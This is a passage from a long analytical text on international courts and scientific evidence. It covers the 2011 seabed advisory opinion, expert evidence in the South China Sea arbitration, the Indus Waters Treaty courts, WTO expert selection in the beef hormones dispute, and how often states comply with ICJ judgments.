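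ITLOS has an eleven-judge Seabed Disputes Chamber for questions about mining the ocean floor beyond national waters. The International Seabed Authority, the UN-linked body that licenses this mining, asked the chamber what obligations a state has when it sponsors a mining company. The chamber answered in a unanimous advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

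The Authority's regulations required sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach as described in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a non-binding UN statement. The judges held that the regulations had made the approach binding. They also held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. The duty applies when the evidence about possible damage is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards such indications fails in its duty.

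The 2011 reasoning changes what an applicant has to prove. Suppose a company plans to collect metal-rich lumps from the seabed, and two published studies suggest that the mud it stirs up could smother animals many kilometres away. An applicant would struggle to prove that this will happen, but it can win by proving that the studies exist and are credible enough to take seriously, and that the sponsoring state did nothing about them. Documents can establish most of that, as they did for the procedural breaches in Pulp Mills.

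The opinion also set limits, since the Rio wording covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, requires only cost-effective measures, and lets the standard vary with a state's capabilities. The judges did not explain what makes an indication "plausible", so a respondent could still argue that the two studies were speculative. A commentary from the American Society of International Law suggested that the most significant passage recognised a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The due diligence point is probably more useful to a litigant, because most environmental treaties already contain such a duty. ITLOS applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases in 2024.

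Scientific uncertainty does not by itself require the respondent to prove that its activity is safe. Ireland argued for reversing the burden of proof in this way in 2001, and ITLOS recorded the argument without adopting it. The ICJ rejected a similar argument from Argentina in 2010. Some treaties do reverse the burden. A 1996 protocol bans dumping any waste at sea except a short list of approved types. A company applying for a seabed contract must submit an assessment of the environmental impact.

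The seabed rules also require companies and sponsoring states to help set up "impact reference zones", where mining takes place, and "preservation reference zones", where it does not. Comparing the two shows what effects the mining had. A tribunal hearing a claim ten years later would have better data than the judges had about the algal bloom in the River Uruguay.

### Reefs in the South China Sea

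China began building artificial islands on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands at the end of 2013. The Philippines had started an arbitration against China that January. According to the arbitrators' award, *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, July 2016), China created about 12.8 million square metres of land from dredged coral, rock and sand. China rejected the case from the start and took no part.

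China did not take part, but as at the ICJ, this did not automatically win the case for the Philippines. The arbitrators put written questions to the Philippines' experts and appointed their own. According to the award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they sent China the hydrographer Grant Boyes's CV and declaration of independence for comment. China sent back such correspondence throughout the case.

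Boyes's field mattered because a state can claim a belt of sea around a rock that stays above water at high tide, but usually not around one that is submerged. The new islands had buried much of the evidence, so the arbitrators obtained historical surveys and let both governments comment on them. They found that Gaven Reef and McKennan Reef did rise above high tide, contrary to the Philippines' claim, so an absent respondent can evidently still win a point if the judges look for evidence themselves.

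The Philippines had called the marine biologist Kent Carpenter as an expert on the damage to the reefs. The arbitrators commissioned a second opinion from three coral specialists, Sebastian Ferse, Peter Mumby and Selina Ward, who thought Carpenter had overstated some of the damage and understated other parts. China had said publicly that its construction would not harm the ecosystem. The arbitrators asked the Philippines and the specialists to find what Chinese officials and scientists had written in support of this, and the specialists answered each claim.

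| Chinese scientists' claim | What the appointed specialists found |
|---|---|
| The works were timed to avoid the spawning of snapper, tuna and bonito | Satellite and aerial images showed construction in those months |
| Builders kept fine sand out of the water | Images showed sediment in the water around every site |
| Badly damaged reefs could recover fully in 50 to 100 years | Large parts are permanently lost, and big corals elsewhere need over a century to regrow |
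| The sites contained dead coral | At four reefs the builders took material from shallow reef habitat |

The arbitrators had "no doubt" that the construction had caused devastating and long-lasting damage, and found China in breach of its duties to protect the marine environment. They did not need a precautionary argument, since the damage was visible in satellite images. The specialists were much less sure about fisheries across the wider sea. They said that few studies existed and that knock-on effects "cannot be ruled out", but the finding of breach did not depend on those effects. The arbitrators declined to rule on whether China had tolerated fishing with cyanide and explosives, because they had little recent evidence.

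In the South China Sea arbitration, China said it had assessed the environmental impact of its construction beforehand, but it did not supply the assessment when asked. The arbitrators could not tell whether an adequate one existed. They still found a breach, because the convention requires a state to communicate its assessment as well as make it.

The arbitrators also appointed Captain Gurpreet Singhota, an expert on navigational safety, to examine encounters near Scarborough Shoal in 2012, when Chinese government ships cut across Philippine vessels at high speed. Like the Philippines' own expert, he concluded that the manoeuvres broke the international rules for preventing collisions, and the arbitrators agreed. This question was much easier than the one about the reefs, because the rules describe fairly precisely how one ship should behave near another.

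The findings are weaker because Chinese scientists never replied to the specialists' report, which relied heavily on overhead images, and no procedure could remove that weakness. A reply would probably not have changed the finding on the buried reefs, but it might have changed the estimates of how long the other reefs will take to recover.

### Waiting and stopping both have costs

The argument for acting early is that some harm cannot be undone. The Philippines never asked for an interim order in its South China Sea case against China, and by the time it won, China had already covered several reefs with concrete. A court can award money or an apology after the damage, but it cannot restore a reef that took centuries to grow.

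Suppose that stopping an activity until the final ruling would cost $10 million, and that the harm the activity might cause would cost $1 billion. If an interim order would certainly prevent the harm, it is worth making once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. That is far below the probability any court would accept as proof of a breach, which is a good reason to require less evidence at the interim stage.

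An order often removes only part of the risk. If it would cut the chance of collapse by a tenth, because other fleets keep fishing, then by the same calculation the probability of collapse must exceed 10% to justify the order. Applicants can also easily inflate the estimate of harm. By describing a large enough disaster, an applicant could justify stopping almost anything, however thin its evidence, so a tribunal needs some minimum of scientific support before making this comparison. The phrase "plausible indications" is a rough attempt to set that minimum.

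Stopping an activity can also prolong the uncertainty. Japan argued that its extra fishing would show whether the tuna could recover, and limiting the experiment delayed any findings. Japan's argument would have been stronger if it had agreed from the start to count the experimental catch against its quota, which would have produced much of the same information at little extra risk to the stock.

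ITLOS has mostly avoided the hardest choices by ordering measures that restrict states only lightly. Japan could keep fishing up to its quota, Singapore could keep building, and the United Kingdom only had to share information. This approach works when the dangerous part of an activity can be separated from the rest, or when there is time to redesign the activity, but it offers little protection when the only safe course is to stop.

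States that obtain an unjustified order also lose very little. English courts normally require a party seeking an interim injunction to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified. International tribunals do not regularly require such a promise, and Japan had none to rely on when the tuna order lapsed. Requiring one would discourage weak requests, but it would also deter poor states from bringing good ones, and those states often have the coasts and fisheries most at risk.

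## Specialised chambers and scientists as judges

In the tuna, Pulp Mills and whaling cases, scientists could advise the judges or argue before them, but only lawyers decided the outcome. Several courts can seat specialists beside the judges, and some treaties let scientists or engineers decide disputes themselves. States and courts have rarely used most of these options. The main exception is the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, under which engineers have been ruling on dams since 2007.

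### Assessors and the environmental chamber

Article 30 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice allows for assessors, specialists who sit with the judges and join their private deliberations but do not vote. Under the Court's Rules, the judges can appoint assessors on their own initiative or at a party's request, by majority in a secret ballot, but they have never done so.

Assessors would give much of their advice after the hearings, when neither government could hear or answer it. Gaja (2016), in *Assessing Expert Evidence in the ICJ*, accepts that the Court may informally consult "invisible" experts, but only if their views are unlikely to affect the decision. An assessor's views probably would, since there is little other reason to appoint one. The judges could reduce the problem by sending the assessor's main technical points to both sides for comment before they rule.

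The Court has also tried specialised chambers, which are small groups of its own judges. Its predecessor between the world wars had chambers for labour and transport disputes, with technical assessors available, but no state ever used them, according to Chartier's *Chamber for Environmental Matters*. In July 1993 the ICJ created a seven-judge chamber for environmental cases. Its announcement, *Constitution of a Chamber of the International Court of Justice* (1993), noted that two of the eleven cases then before it had important environmental implications. Some lawyers were calling for a separate environmental court at the time, and several commentators think the ICJ wanted to show that one was unnecessary.

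No state brought the chamber a case in thirteen years, and in 2006 the Court stopped electing members to it. Chartier lists several explanations. Both parties had to ask for the chamber, and they had little reason to, because its procedure was almost the same as the full Court's and its members were not necessarily environmental experts. States that wanted a smaller bench could instead ask for a chamber formed for their case alone, and the Court would consult them about its members. Some governments may also have feared that an environmental chamber would be too activist.

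Rosalyn Higgins, then the Court's President, told the UN General Assembly that states preferred to keep environmental law within international law as a whole. She noted that Hungary and Slovakia had taken their dispute over dams on the Danube to the full Court, as Argentina had with Pulp Mills in May 2006. Her explanation is the most favourable to the Court, but the chamber had ordinary judges and ordinary procedures, so it was a poor test of whether states want specialists.

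### Specialists in the law of the sea

The Seabed Disputes Chamber can decide disputes about seabed mining, including some that involve companies, but its only case in its first 25 years was the 2011 opinion on sponsoring states. Its members are ITLOS judges, who specialise in the law of the sea, and the treaty does not require them to know any geology or biology.

Article 289 of the 1982 convention provides for experts whose role is closer to that of the ICJ's assessors. According to *Experts*, from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a tribunal facing scientific or technical questions can choose, in consultation with the parties, at least two experts to sit with it and join its deliberations without a vote. ITLOS appointed none in the tuna, MOX plant or Straits of Johor cases, though all three depended partly on disputed science.

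Annex VIII of the convention gives specialists the largest role, because it lets them vote. It covers disputes about fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and shipping. Each member state can nominate two experts in each field, and UN bodies keep the lists. Each side in a dispute picks two of the five arbitrators, preferably from the relevant list, and the two governments try to agree on the fifth, who serves as president. The arbitrators can be scientists, lawyers or a mixture. The two states can instead ask the tribunal only to establish the facts, and its findings are then conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise.

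No state is known to have used Annex VIII arbitration. It applies only if both sides have accepted it, and few countries have. Otherwise the dispute normally goes to ordinary arbitrators, who need not know any science. A government that accepts the specialist procedure also gives up some control before it knows whether its case will be stronger on the science or on the law.

### Engineers and lawyers on the Indus

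The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank brokered, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they reach Pakistan, but they must be run-of-river plants, which store little water, and must meet detailed design limits. Pakistan fears that a large reservoir with low openings would let India withhold water or release it suddenly.

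A commission with one member from each country deals with disagreements first. If it cannot resolve them, the treaty provides for two kinds of decision-maker. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025) sets out their powers.

| | Neutral expert | Court of arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One highly qualified engineer | A panel of lawyers and engineers, seven at full strength |
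| Questions | A fixed list of technical ones | Disputes about the treaty's meaning and application |
| Reach | The plant in question | Can cover all new Indian plants on the western rivers |
| Effect | Final, if the question is on the list | Final, and controls later experts and courts |

The first neutral expert, the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, ruled on India's Baglihar dam in 2007. He told India to lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres, raise the turbine intakes by 3 metres and reduce the working storage. But he relied heavily on modern engineering practice and allowed the large gated openings that worried Pakistan most, because they helped the dam pass floods and silt.

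In 2010 Pakistan took a dispute over India's Kishenganga hydroelectric plant to a court of arbitration. The plant diverts water from one tributary of the Jhelum to another, which leaves less for a Pakistani plant downstream. One of the seven arbitrators was Howard Wheater, the hydrologist who had addressed the ICJ for Argentina in Pulp Mills. Another was Bruno Simma, who had dissented in that case because the Court had not appointed its own experts.

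In 2013 the arbitrators held that India could divert the river but had to leave at least 9 cubic metres a second flowing in it, where India had proposed 4.25. They thought that environmental considerations alone would justify about 12, but settled on 9 so that India could still generate power in the driest months. They also barred India from emptying reservoirs to flush out silt, which Lafitte had regarded as good practice, except in an unforeseen emergency. The ban applied to Kishenganga and to later plants.

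The two governments then disagreed over the design of Kishenganga and of Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration. Six weeks later India asked for a neutral expert on questions that were "essentially identical", according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). Each chose the kind of decision-maker that had served it better before. The World Bank, which helps appoint both, paused the appointments that December and let them go ahead in 2022. India argued that the treaty did not allow parallel proceedings. It pleaded before the expert, the French engineer Michel Lino, but boycotted the court.

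India never named its two arbitrators, so the court has five members. Wouter Buytaert is a hydrologist, Donald Blackmore is a water engineer, and the other three are lawyers. One of them, Awn Al-Khasawneh, once belonged to the ICJ's environmental chamber and wrote the Pulp Mills dissent with Simma.

With India absent, nobody was there to challenge Pakistan's engineering evidence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) describes how the arbitrators responded. They looked for India's views in the commission's records and the two earlier cases, and ordered Pakistan to hand over papers in which India had stated them. They questioned Pakistan's team in writing and at the hearing. They also visited a Pakistani plant on the same river system, with a neutral observer and a video record for India. They learned from the visit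 how such plants work, but they did not inspect Kishenganga or Ratle.

In its award of August 2025, the court held that India must start from the treaty's limits and may apply good engineering practice only within them. For example, India must try to design a plant without low openings, and if one is necessary, make it as small and as high as the treaty's standards allow. If Pakistan objects, India must show that the design complies. The ICJ had refused to put a similar burden on Uruguay, but here the court was interpreting an exception to a general duty to let the water flow.

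The hardest question was about pondage, the water a plant stores for a few hours or days so that it can generate when demand is high. The treaty caps it at twice the pondage "required for Firm Power", which is the power a plant can produce from a historically low river flow. Pakistan argued that only the river's flow matters. The arbitrators noted that lawyers and engineers had drafted the treaty together, and they read the phrase as dam engineers at the time would have understood it. On that reading, the cap also depends on how the plant will run.

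As a simplified example, suppose 50 cubic metres of water a second reach the dam. A plant that generates for 12 hours a day has to store the other 12 hours' flow, 2.16 million cubic metres, and its cap is twice that, 4.32 million. If the plant generates for only 4 hours a day, it has to store 3.6 million, and the cap rises to 7.2 million. India could therefore justify a bigger reservoir by planning, on paper, to run powerful turbines in short bursts.

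The court accepted this reading by four votes to one, with Al-Khasawneh dissenting, but required a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of the plant's capacity and load. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) reports that Pakistan asked for more detail. The projection must match how India will actually operate the plant. The court will presume that the load is acceptable if the plant supplies power at times of peak demand and spreads it over the week as the grid needs. Pakistan was the only party to take part and still lost the main argument about pondage, which is some evidence that the court tested the engineering itself.

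In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The court ruled in June 2025 that this did not affect its own powers or any that the neutral expert had. In March 2026 Pakistan asked the arbitrators to rule on the treaty's status and to restrict work at Ratle. Pakistan also sought directions on disclosing documents from Lino's proceedings as evidence, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026).

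On 31 August 2026 the court held unanimously that the treaty was still fully in force. India had accused Pakistan of supporting terrorism, but the arbitrators found that this would not be a material breach of a treaty that does not deal with terrorism (Daily Sabah, *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*). They also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels on Ratle's dam wall and intake until 90 days after Lino's decision, which *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026) dates to July 2027. The order allows the design to be changed while the engineer decides whether it is lawful.

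The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* reports that Lino's process stopped after India's announcement. This conflicts with the court's expected date, so probably only India's participation ended. India replied that the court's rulings would not affect its projects, and its terms had not changed in October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

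### How the WTO consults scientists

Members of WTO panels are usually trade officials or lawyers. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, they should seek advice on scientific questions from experts they choose in consultation with the parties. A panel typically asks international organisations to suggest experts, and candidates disclose their interests. Both parties can object to candidates before the panel chooses. The experts do not join the deliberations or vote.

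The dispute over beef hormones shows how hard it can be to find neutral experts. The European Union (EU) banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO found in 1998 that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, and in 1999 it let the United States impose sanctions worth $116.8 million a year. The EU then commissioned new studies, adopted a revised ban in 2003 and brought a second case to have the American and Canadian sanctions lifted.

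The main scientific disagreement was about oestradiol, a natural hormone that can cause cancer. A joint committee of the UN's food and health agencies had concluded that people could safely consume up to 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight each day. The EU's scientists thought that oestradiol could damage DNA directly, so they could not identify a safe dose. The tiny residues in treated beef are probably harmless if a safe dose exists, but otherwise every extra dose adds some risk, however small.

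The panel chose six experts. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in the UN committee's evaluations of these hormones. The EU's risk assessment rejected the committee's conclusions, so the panel was asking the two to judge criticism of work they had helped to produce. The EU objected, but the panel kept them, partly because they could explain the committee's work. In 2008 the Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from WTO panels, held that keeping them had compromised the panel's independence and impartiality.

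The Appellate Body also held that the panel had gone beyond the test later quoted in the whaling case by deciding for itself which scientists were right. It reversed the panel's main findings but could not settle whether the new ban was lawful. The governments negotiated a deal in 2009 that gave the United States a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

The ruling on the experts was right, since Boisseau and Boobis could have explained the committee's work as witnesses without also advising the panel on whether it was sound. But in a small field, the people who know most have often sat on the official committee, published work supporting one side or worked for industry. A panel that excludes all of them may end up with experts who have to learn the subject during the case.

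### Do adjudicators need to understand the science unaided?

Some lawyers think ordinary judges can cope with technical evidence because their task is to decide whether a party has proved its case, and good procedure makes this possible. The judges in the whaling case needed no biology to see that Japan's fin whale target fell short of the number its own researchers had calculated. A scientist on the bench would also be an expert in only one or two fields. Pulp Mills involved river currents, algae and dioxins in fish. A hydrologist would have known little more than the other judges about the last two, but they might have deferred to the hydrologist anyway.

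An expert adjudicator's private knowledge is also harder to test than a witness's. The other side's lawyers can point out that a witness has relied on an outdated study, but nobody outside the deliberations will know if an arbitrator relies on one there.

Those who want scientists on the bench reply that testing evidence depends on a capable opponent, and India's boycott shows that there may not be one. Judges also have to notice which question matters. In Pulp Mills, a hydrologist would probably have asked how diluted the waste water was at a particular wetland. The Kishenganga arbitrators had a harder task than checking a party's figure, because they had to set the minimum flow themselves. The ICJ could reject Japan's catch targets without proposing others, but a court that must choose and defend a number needs someone who understands the effects of each choice.

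Specialists add little as judges when a treaty contains a clear limit or a state's own reasoning is incoherent. They seem most worth appointing when the adjudicators must design a remedy, interpret terms that engineers wrote or work without one of the parties. Even then, they should not sit alone. Lafitte gave modern engineering practice more weight than the 2025 court thought the treaty allowed, and the court's two non-lawyers agreed with their colleagues on this point.

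A court of lawyers and scientists can still let the parties respond to what its members know from outside the evidence. After the 2024 hearing, the Indus arbitrators invited both governments to comment on matters that had since come to their attention, and Pakistan did so before the court ruled.

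## Whether losing states comply

India responded to the 2026 award on the Indus treaty by saying it would continue with its dams. A losing state can do this because international courts have no police. They rely on states' promise in the UN Charter to comply, which the UN Security Council has the power to enforce but never has. Most losing states still carry out at least part of what a court orders, but the share depends heavily on which cases a study includes and what it counts as compliance.

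### The duty and the veto

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. A state that ignores a judgment therefore breaches the Charter as well as whatever treaty it had already broken. The other party can then turn to the Security Council, which can recommend or order steps to enforce the judgment but does not have to act. Judge Sebutinde has described compliance as a voluntary act by sovereign states and enforcement as a political process, which is accurate about practice, though the duty to comply is legally binding.

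The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto its decisions. The Charter requires states to abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, but not from votes under Article 94 on enforcing ICJ judgments. A permanent member that loses at the ICJ can therefore veto enforcement against itself.

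*The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) found that the UN Security Council has never used its power to enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and that only one state, Nicaragua, has formally invoked that power. The Council has been more useful when the losing state was willing to comply. In 1994 the ICJ awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, desert that Libya had occupied. After the two governments agreed on a withdrawal, the Council sent observers to watch the Libyan troops leave.

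Judgments under the law of the sea convention are also binding, but the convention assigns no political body to enforce them. The WTO has stronger enforcement than either system because it can let the winning state impose trade sanctions, as it did over hormone-treated beef.

### Japan after the whaling judgment

Japan said it would obey the ICJ's 2014 order to end JARPA II, and its ships killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. But in November 2014 it proposed a successor, NEWREP-A, which would kill 333 minke whales a year for twelve years.

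The plan addressed many of the Court's criticisms of JARPA II. It had an end date, covered only one species, explained its sample size and included tests of non-lethal methods. But an expert panel that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) convened in early 2015 concluded that Japan had not shown it needed to kill whales for the research. The IWC had also asked governments, in a non-binding resolution, not to issue new permits until it had considered them in light of the judgment. Japan still sent its fleet out in December 2015.

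NEWREP-A's target of 333 minke whales a year was 61% below the 850 set under JARPA II, the programme the Court stopped. But Japan caught all 333 in each of NEWREP-A's four seasons, more than it caught each year in the last years of JARPA II, when the catch fell as low as 103.

In October 2015, two months before its whaling fleet sailed, Japan changed its declaration accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on the sea's living resources, or about their conservation, management or exploitation. The whaling convention does not itself give the ICJ jurisdiction, so Australia could no longer bring a case about NEWREP-A there. Australia could still have asked the Court to interpret the 2014 judgment, which requires no new consent from Japan, but the judges would probably have replied that their order applied only to JARPA II.

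Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention, three months after the IWC voted down its proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day Japanese whalers began hunting commercially in Japan's territorial sea and its 200-nautical-mile economic zone, and Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Japanese whalers caught 294 whales in 2023. In 2024 the government added fin whales to the permitted species, and the fleet took 30, compared with 18 in JARPA II's first seven seasons.

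| What Japan did | Did the judgment cover it? | Does it count as compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ended JARPA II (2014) | Yes | Yes |
| Started NEWREP-A (2015) | Only in the reasoning, which the Court expected Japan to take into account | The order, yes; the reasoning, doubtful |
| Excluded marine-life disputes (2015) | No | Lawful, but it prevented a second ruling |
| Left the convention (2019) | No | Lawful, and it ended the duty Japan had broken |
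| Whales commercially in its own waters (since 2019) | No | Outside the judgment, though the convention's zero catch limits would have forbidden it |

*Patience and Perseverance*, Webb's survey of how states respond to international judgments, lists the whaling case under "no compliance", citing NEWREP-A and a similar programme in the North Pacific. That seems too harsh. The Court ordered Japan to end one programme, and Japan ended it. The Court stated its expectation about future permits in its reasoning but not in its orders, and no court ever decided whether NEWREP-A was reasonable research. But "full compliance" would be too generous, because Japan resumed the same activity in the same sea under a new name and made sure that nobody could challenge it.

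Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic five years after the judgment, as Australia had wanted. The judgment was at most one cause among several, since the fleet was expensive to run, demand for the meat was low and the vote in the IWC had gone badly for Japan. A state may obey an order without changing much, or it may later do what the winner hoped for mainly because of its own interests.

### Nicaragua, Uganda and Russia

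The clearest refusal to comply is still by the United States in the 1980s. Nicaragua sued in 1984 over the mining of its harbours and American support for the Contras, a rebel army. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in November 1984 and took no further part in the case. In 1985 it ended its declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In June 1986 the Court held that the United States had violated the bans on using force and on intervening in another state's affairs, and owed reparations. Congress approved $100 million for the Contras the same year.

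Nicaragua went to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for "full and immediate compliance". Garay and colleagues note that the General Assembly adopted almost the same text within a week. That resolution had no visible effect on American policy. In 1990 Nicaragua elected a new government that wanted American aid, and it withdrew the case in 1991, so the judges never set the compensation.

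After Uganda lost to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court let it pay the $325 million it owed in five instalments of $65 million, due each September from 2022 to 2026. Ugandan media reported the first payment about two weeks after the due date. The terms made paying easier, because the sum was a small fraction of the Congo's claim and the judges had concluded that Uganda could afford it. Even so, the Congo waited almost 17 years for its first payment after the judges found Uganda responsible in 2005.

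Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 by claiming that Ukraine was committing genocide in its eastern regions. Ukraine asked the ICJ to rule that the claim was false and that the Genocide Convention gave Russia no right to use force. On 16 March the Court issued an interim order requiring Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Kremlin's spokesman said "we will not be able to take this decision into account" because Russia had not consented, and Russia continued the war. Gapsa (2022) points out that the judges had required Myanmar to report on its compliance but did not require this of Russia, and suggests that they may have expected Russia to disobey.

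The Kremlin's argument about consent was wrong at the time, because an interim order binds a state from the day the Court makes it, even while jurisdiction is in dispute. For almost two years, Russia disobeyed the order to suspend operations. Then, in February 2024, the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the use of force. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order to suspend operations probably lapsed with that decision, while a separate order not to aggravate the dispute probably survived.

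### What the counts show

Legal scholars have counted compliance for decades, and most of the earlier counts are encouraging. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book found that states had openly defied only four ICJ judgments. These were in *Corfu Channel*, a dispute over Iceland's fishing zone, the case about American hostages in Tehran, and Nicaragua's case against the United States. Even in some of these cases, the losing state eventually took some action. Albania refused to pay the compensation Britain was awarded in 1949 for its damaged ships, but agreed in 1992 to pay $2 million.

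*Why Comply* (Jones, 2014) looked only at judgments on the merits issued after the one in Nicaragua's case, and found no case of direct and lasting defiance. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor up to May 2007. States accepted 25 of them (86%), accepted three more after an appeal and rejected one. Whether the states were democracies made little difference. States complied in all nine cases between two non-democracies, and the one refusal came in a dispute between two democracies.

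Other figures are less encouraging. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Colter Paulson, which found full compliance with 80% of judgments between 1946 and 1987 but only 60% from 1987 to 2004. They also quote ICJ Judge Joan Donoghue, who estimated in 2014 that states had complied with perhaps three-quarters of judgments, depending on how one classifies them.

The most recent detailed count, Webb's, covers 20 final ICJ judgments over about a decade. Of the 18 that her categories account for, states complied fully with five, partially with four and not at all with four, while the other five imposed no obligation. The compliance rate can vary widely depending on how partial compliance and the judgments that imposed no obligation are counted.

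| Counting rule | Complied | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only, leaving out judgments that ordered nothing | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Full or partial compliance | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Every judgment that nobody disobeyed, including those that ordered nothing | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Full or partial, with two doubtful "none" verdicts changed | 10 of 12 | 83% |

The last row counts Japan as having complied and leaves out a 2023 judgment requiring Iran and the United States to negotiate over compensation. Webb rated compliance with that judgment as "none" because nobody had reported talks by October 2023, only seven months later. Some of her favourable ratings are also questionable, since she rated Uganda as fully compliant after it had paid one of five instalments. The sample has only 13 judgments, so reclassifying one changes the compliance rate by about eight percentage points.

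Findings on compliance depend as much on when a study ends as on how it classifies cases. In 2011 the Court held that Greece had broken an agreement by blocking its northern neighbour, then called Macedonia, from joining NATO. Webb dates Greek compliance to February 2019, when Greece ratified its neighbour's membership. By then the neighbour had agreed to change its name, as Greece had wanted all along. The case would look like defiance in a study that ended in 2015 and like compliance in one that ended in 2020, but neither label describes it well.

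Compliance is better in law of the sea cases. Webb found that states appeared to have complied in all but one of 15 cases that reached a final judgment at ITLOS or before arbitrators. The exception was the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. She suggests that these disputes are often technical and limited to a single issue, such as the release of a detained ship. At least one of the cases she counts as compliance ended in a compromise. Russia boycotted an arbitration over its seizure of a Greenpeace ship, was ordered to pay the Netherlands €5.4 million, and settled two years later for €2.7 million.

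States comply with interim orders much less often than with final judgments. In 2023, Matei Alexianu put compliance at around 50% and thought it was falling. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives a similar figure for the period since 2001, when the Court first held that these orders are binding. States often receive them in the middle of a war, when they have the most to lose by obeying. The Court also issues them far more often than it used to. Garay and colleagues count eight in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years.

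According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), every state that the Court has ordered to report on its compliance since 2001 has done so, but only about half complied in substance. A monitoring system that counted only reports would have rated Myanmar as fully compliant, because it filed twelve, running to almost 1,600 pages. Garay and colleagues note, however, that its government went on attacking the Rohingya.

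### Which cases reach the Court

Compliance rates cover only the disputes that states allow a court to decide. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that states might bring only the cases that are easy to resolve.

A made-up example shows how much the mix of cases could affect the compliance rate. Suppose there are 70 minor disputes, in which 90% of losing states would comply with a ruling, and 30 major ones, in which only 20% would. If all the minor disputes and five of the major ones go to court, the compliance rate is about 85%. If all 100 go, it falls to 69%. The rate falls because the court hears more major disputes, even though no state has become less likely to comply.

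Recent lawsuits by states that were not directly injured may explain part of the decline in compliance. The Gambia, South Africa and others have brought such cases under the Genocide Convention. The respondents accepted the Court's jurisdiction when they joined the treaty, often decades earlier, and would probably not agree to these cases today. Garay and colleagues expect losing states to reject such rulings more often, and note that weak applicants have little leverage to make them comply.

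For treaty drafters, the high rate of compliance in boundary cases is poor evidence that a nuclear power would accept a ruling about its weapons, because both governments in a boundary case usually want a settled border. The failed disarmament cases showed that most nuclear powers do not let the International Court of Justice rule on their weapons.

Compliance rates also don't measure whether a state withdraws its consent to jurisdiction after obeying or ignoring a judgment. The United States did this in 1985, and again in 2005, when it left the treaty protocol under which Mexico had sued it over prisoners on death row. In 2012, days after losing waters to Nicaragua, Colombia left the Latin American treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Kenya withdrew its optional clause declaration in 2021, shortly before it lost a maritime boundary case to Somalia. Japan's 2015 exception is another example.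 This matters to a government considering a lawsuit, because it may win the case but lose the chance to bring another against the same state.

### What predicts compliance

Webb reports that earlier studies found little or no link between whether a state agreed to a particular case and whether it obeyed the judgment. Hungary and Slovakia jointly asked the ICJ to rule on their Danube dams and got a judgment in 1997, yet twenty years later they had still not agreed on how to carry it out. Nicaragua, which Costa Rica sued, paid $378,890.59 for environmental damage within five weeks of the 2018 judgment that fixed the sum.

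Whether a state takes part in the case is a better guide to whether it will comply. Iceland, Iran and the United States all stayed away from the merits hearings in cases whose judgments they later defied, and China boycotted the South China Sea case. Boycotting probably does not cause the defiance, though, since a government that has already decided not to obey has little reason to take part.

How much the losing state must give up explains much of the remaining variation in compliance. Nicaragua had only to pay Costa Rica a very small sum, whereas Russia would have had to stop a war. Jones found that judgments are easier to carry out when they involve compromise or leave room for co-operation, and when a close relationship or the threat of conflict makes both sides want a definitive answer. By this reasoning, a state should be more likely to obey a ruling that tells it to change how it runs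 a factory than one that tells it to give up the factory.

Clear orders help compliance, because a vague order gives the losing state a respectable excuse for not complying. In 2022 the Court ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan fishing and research vessels in Nicaragua's waters. Colombian representatives replied that the judges had "never ordered us to leave", and that the navy could stay. However, a state can more easily obey a precise order to the letter while avoiding its purpose. The order against JARPA II was clear, but Japan could satisfy it by starting a programme with another name.

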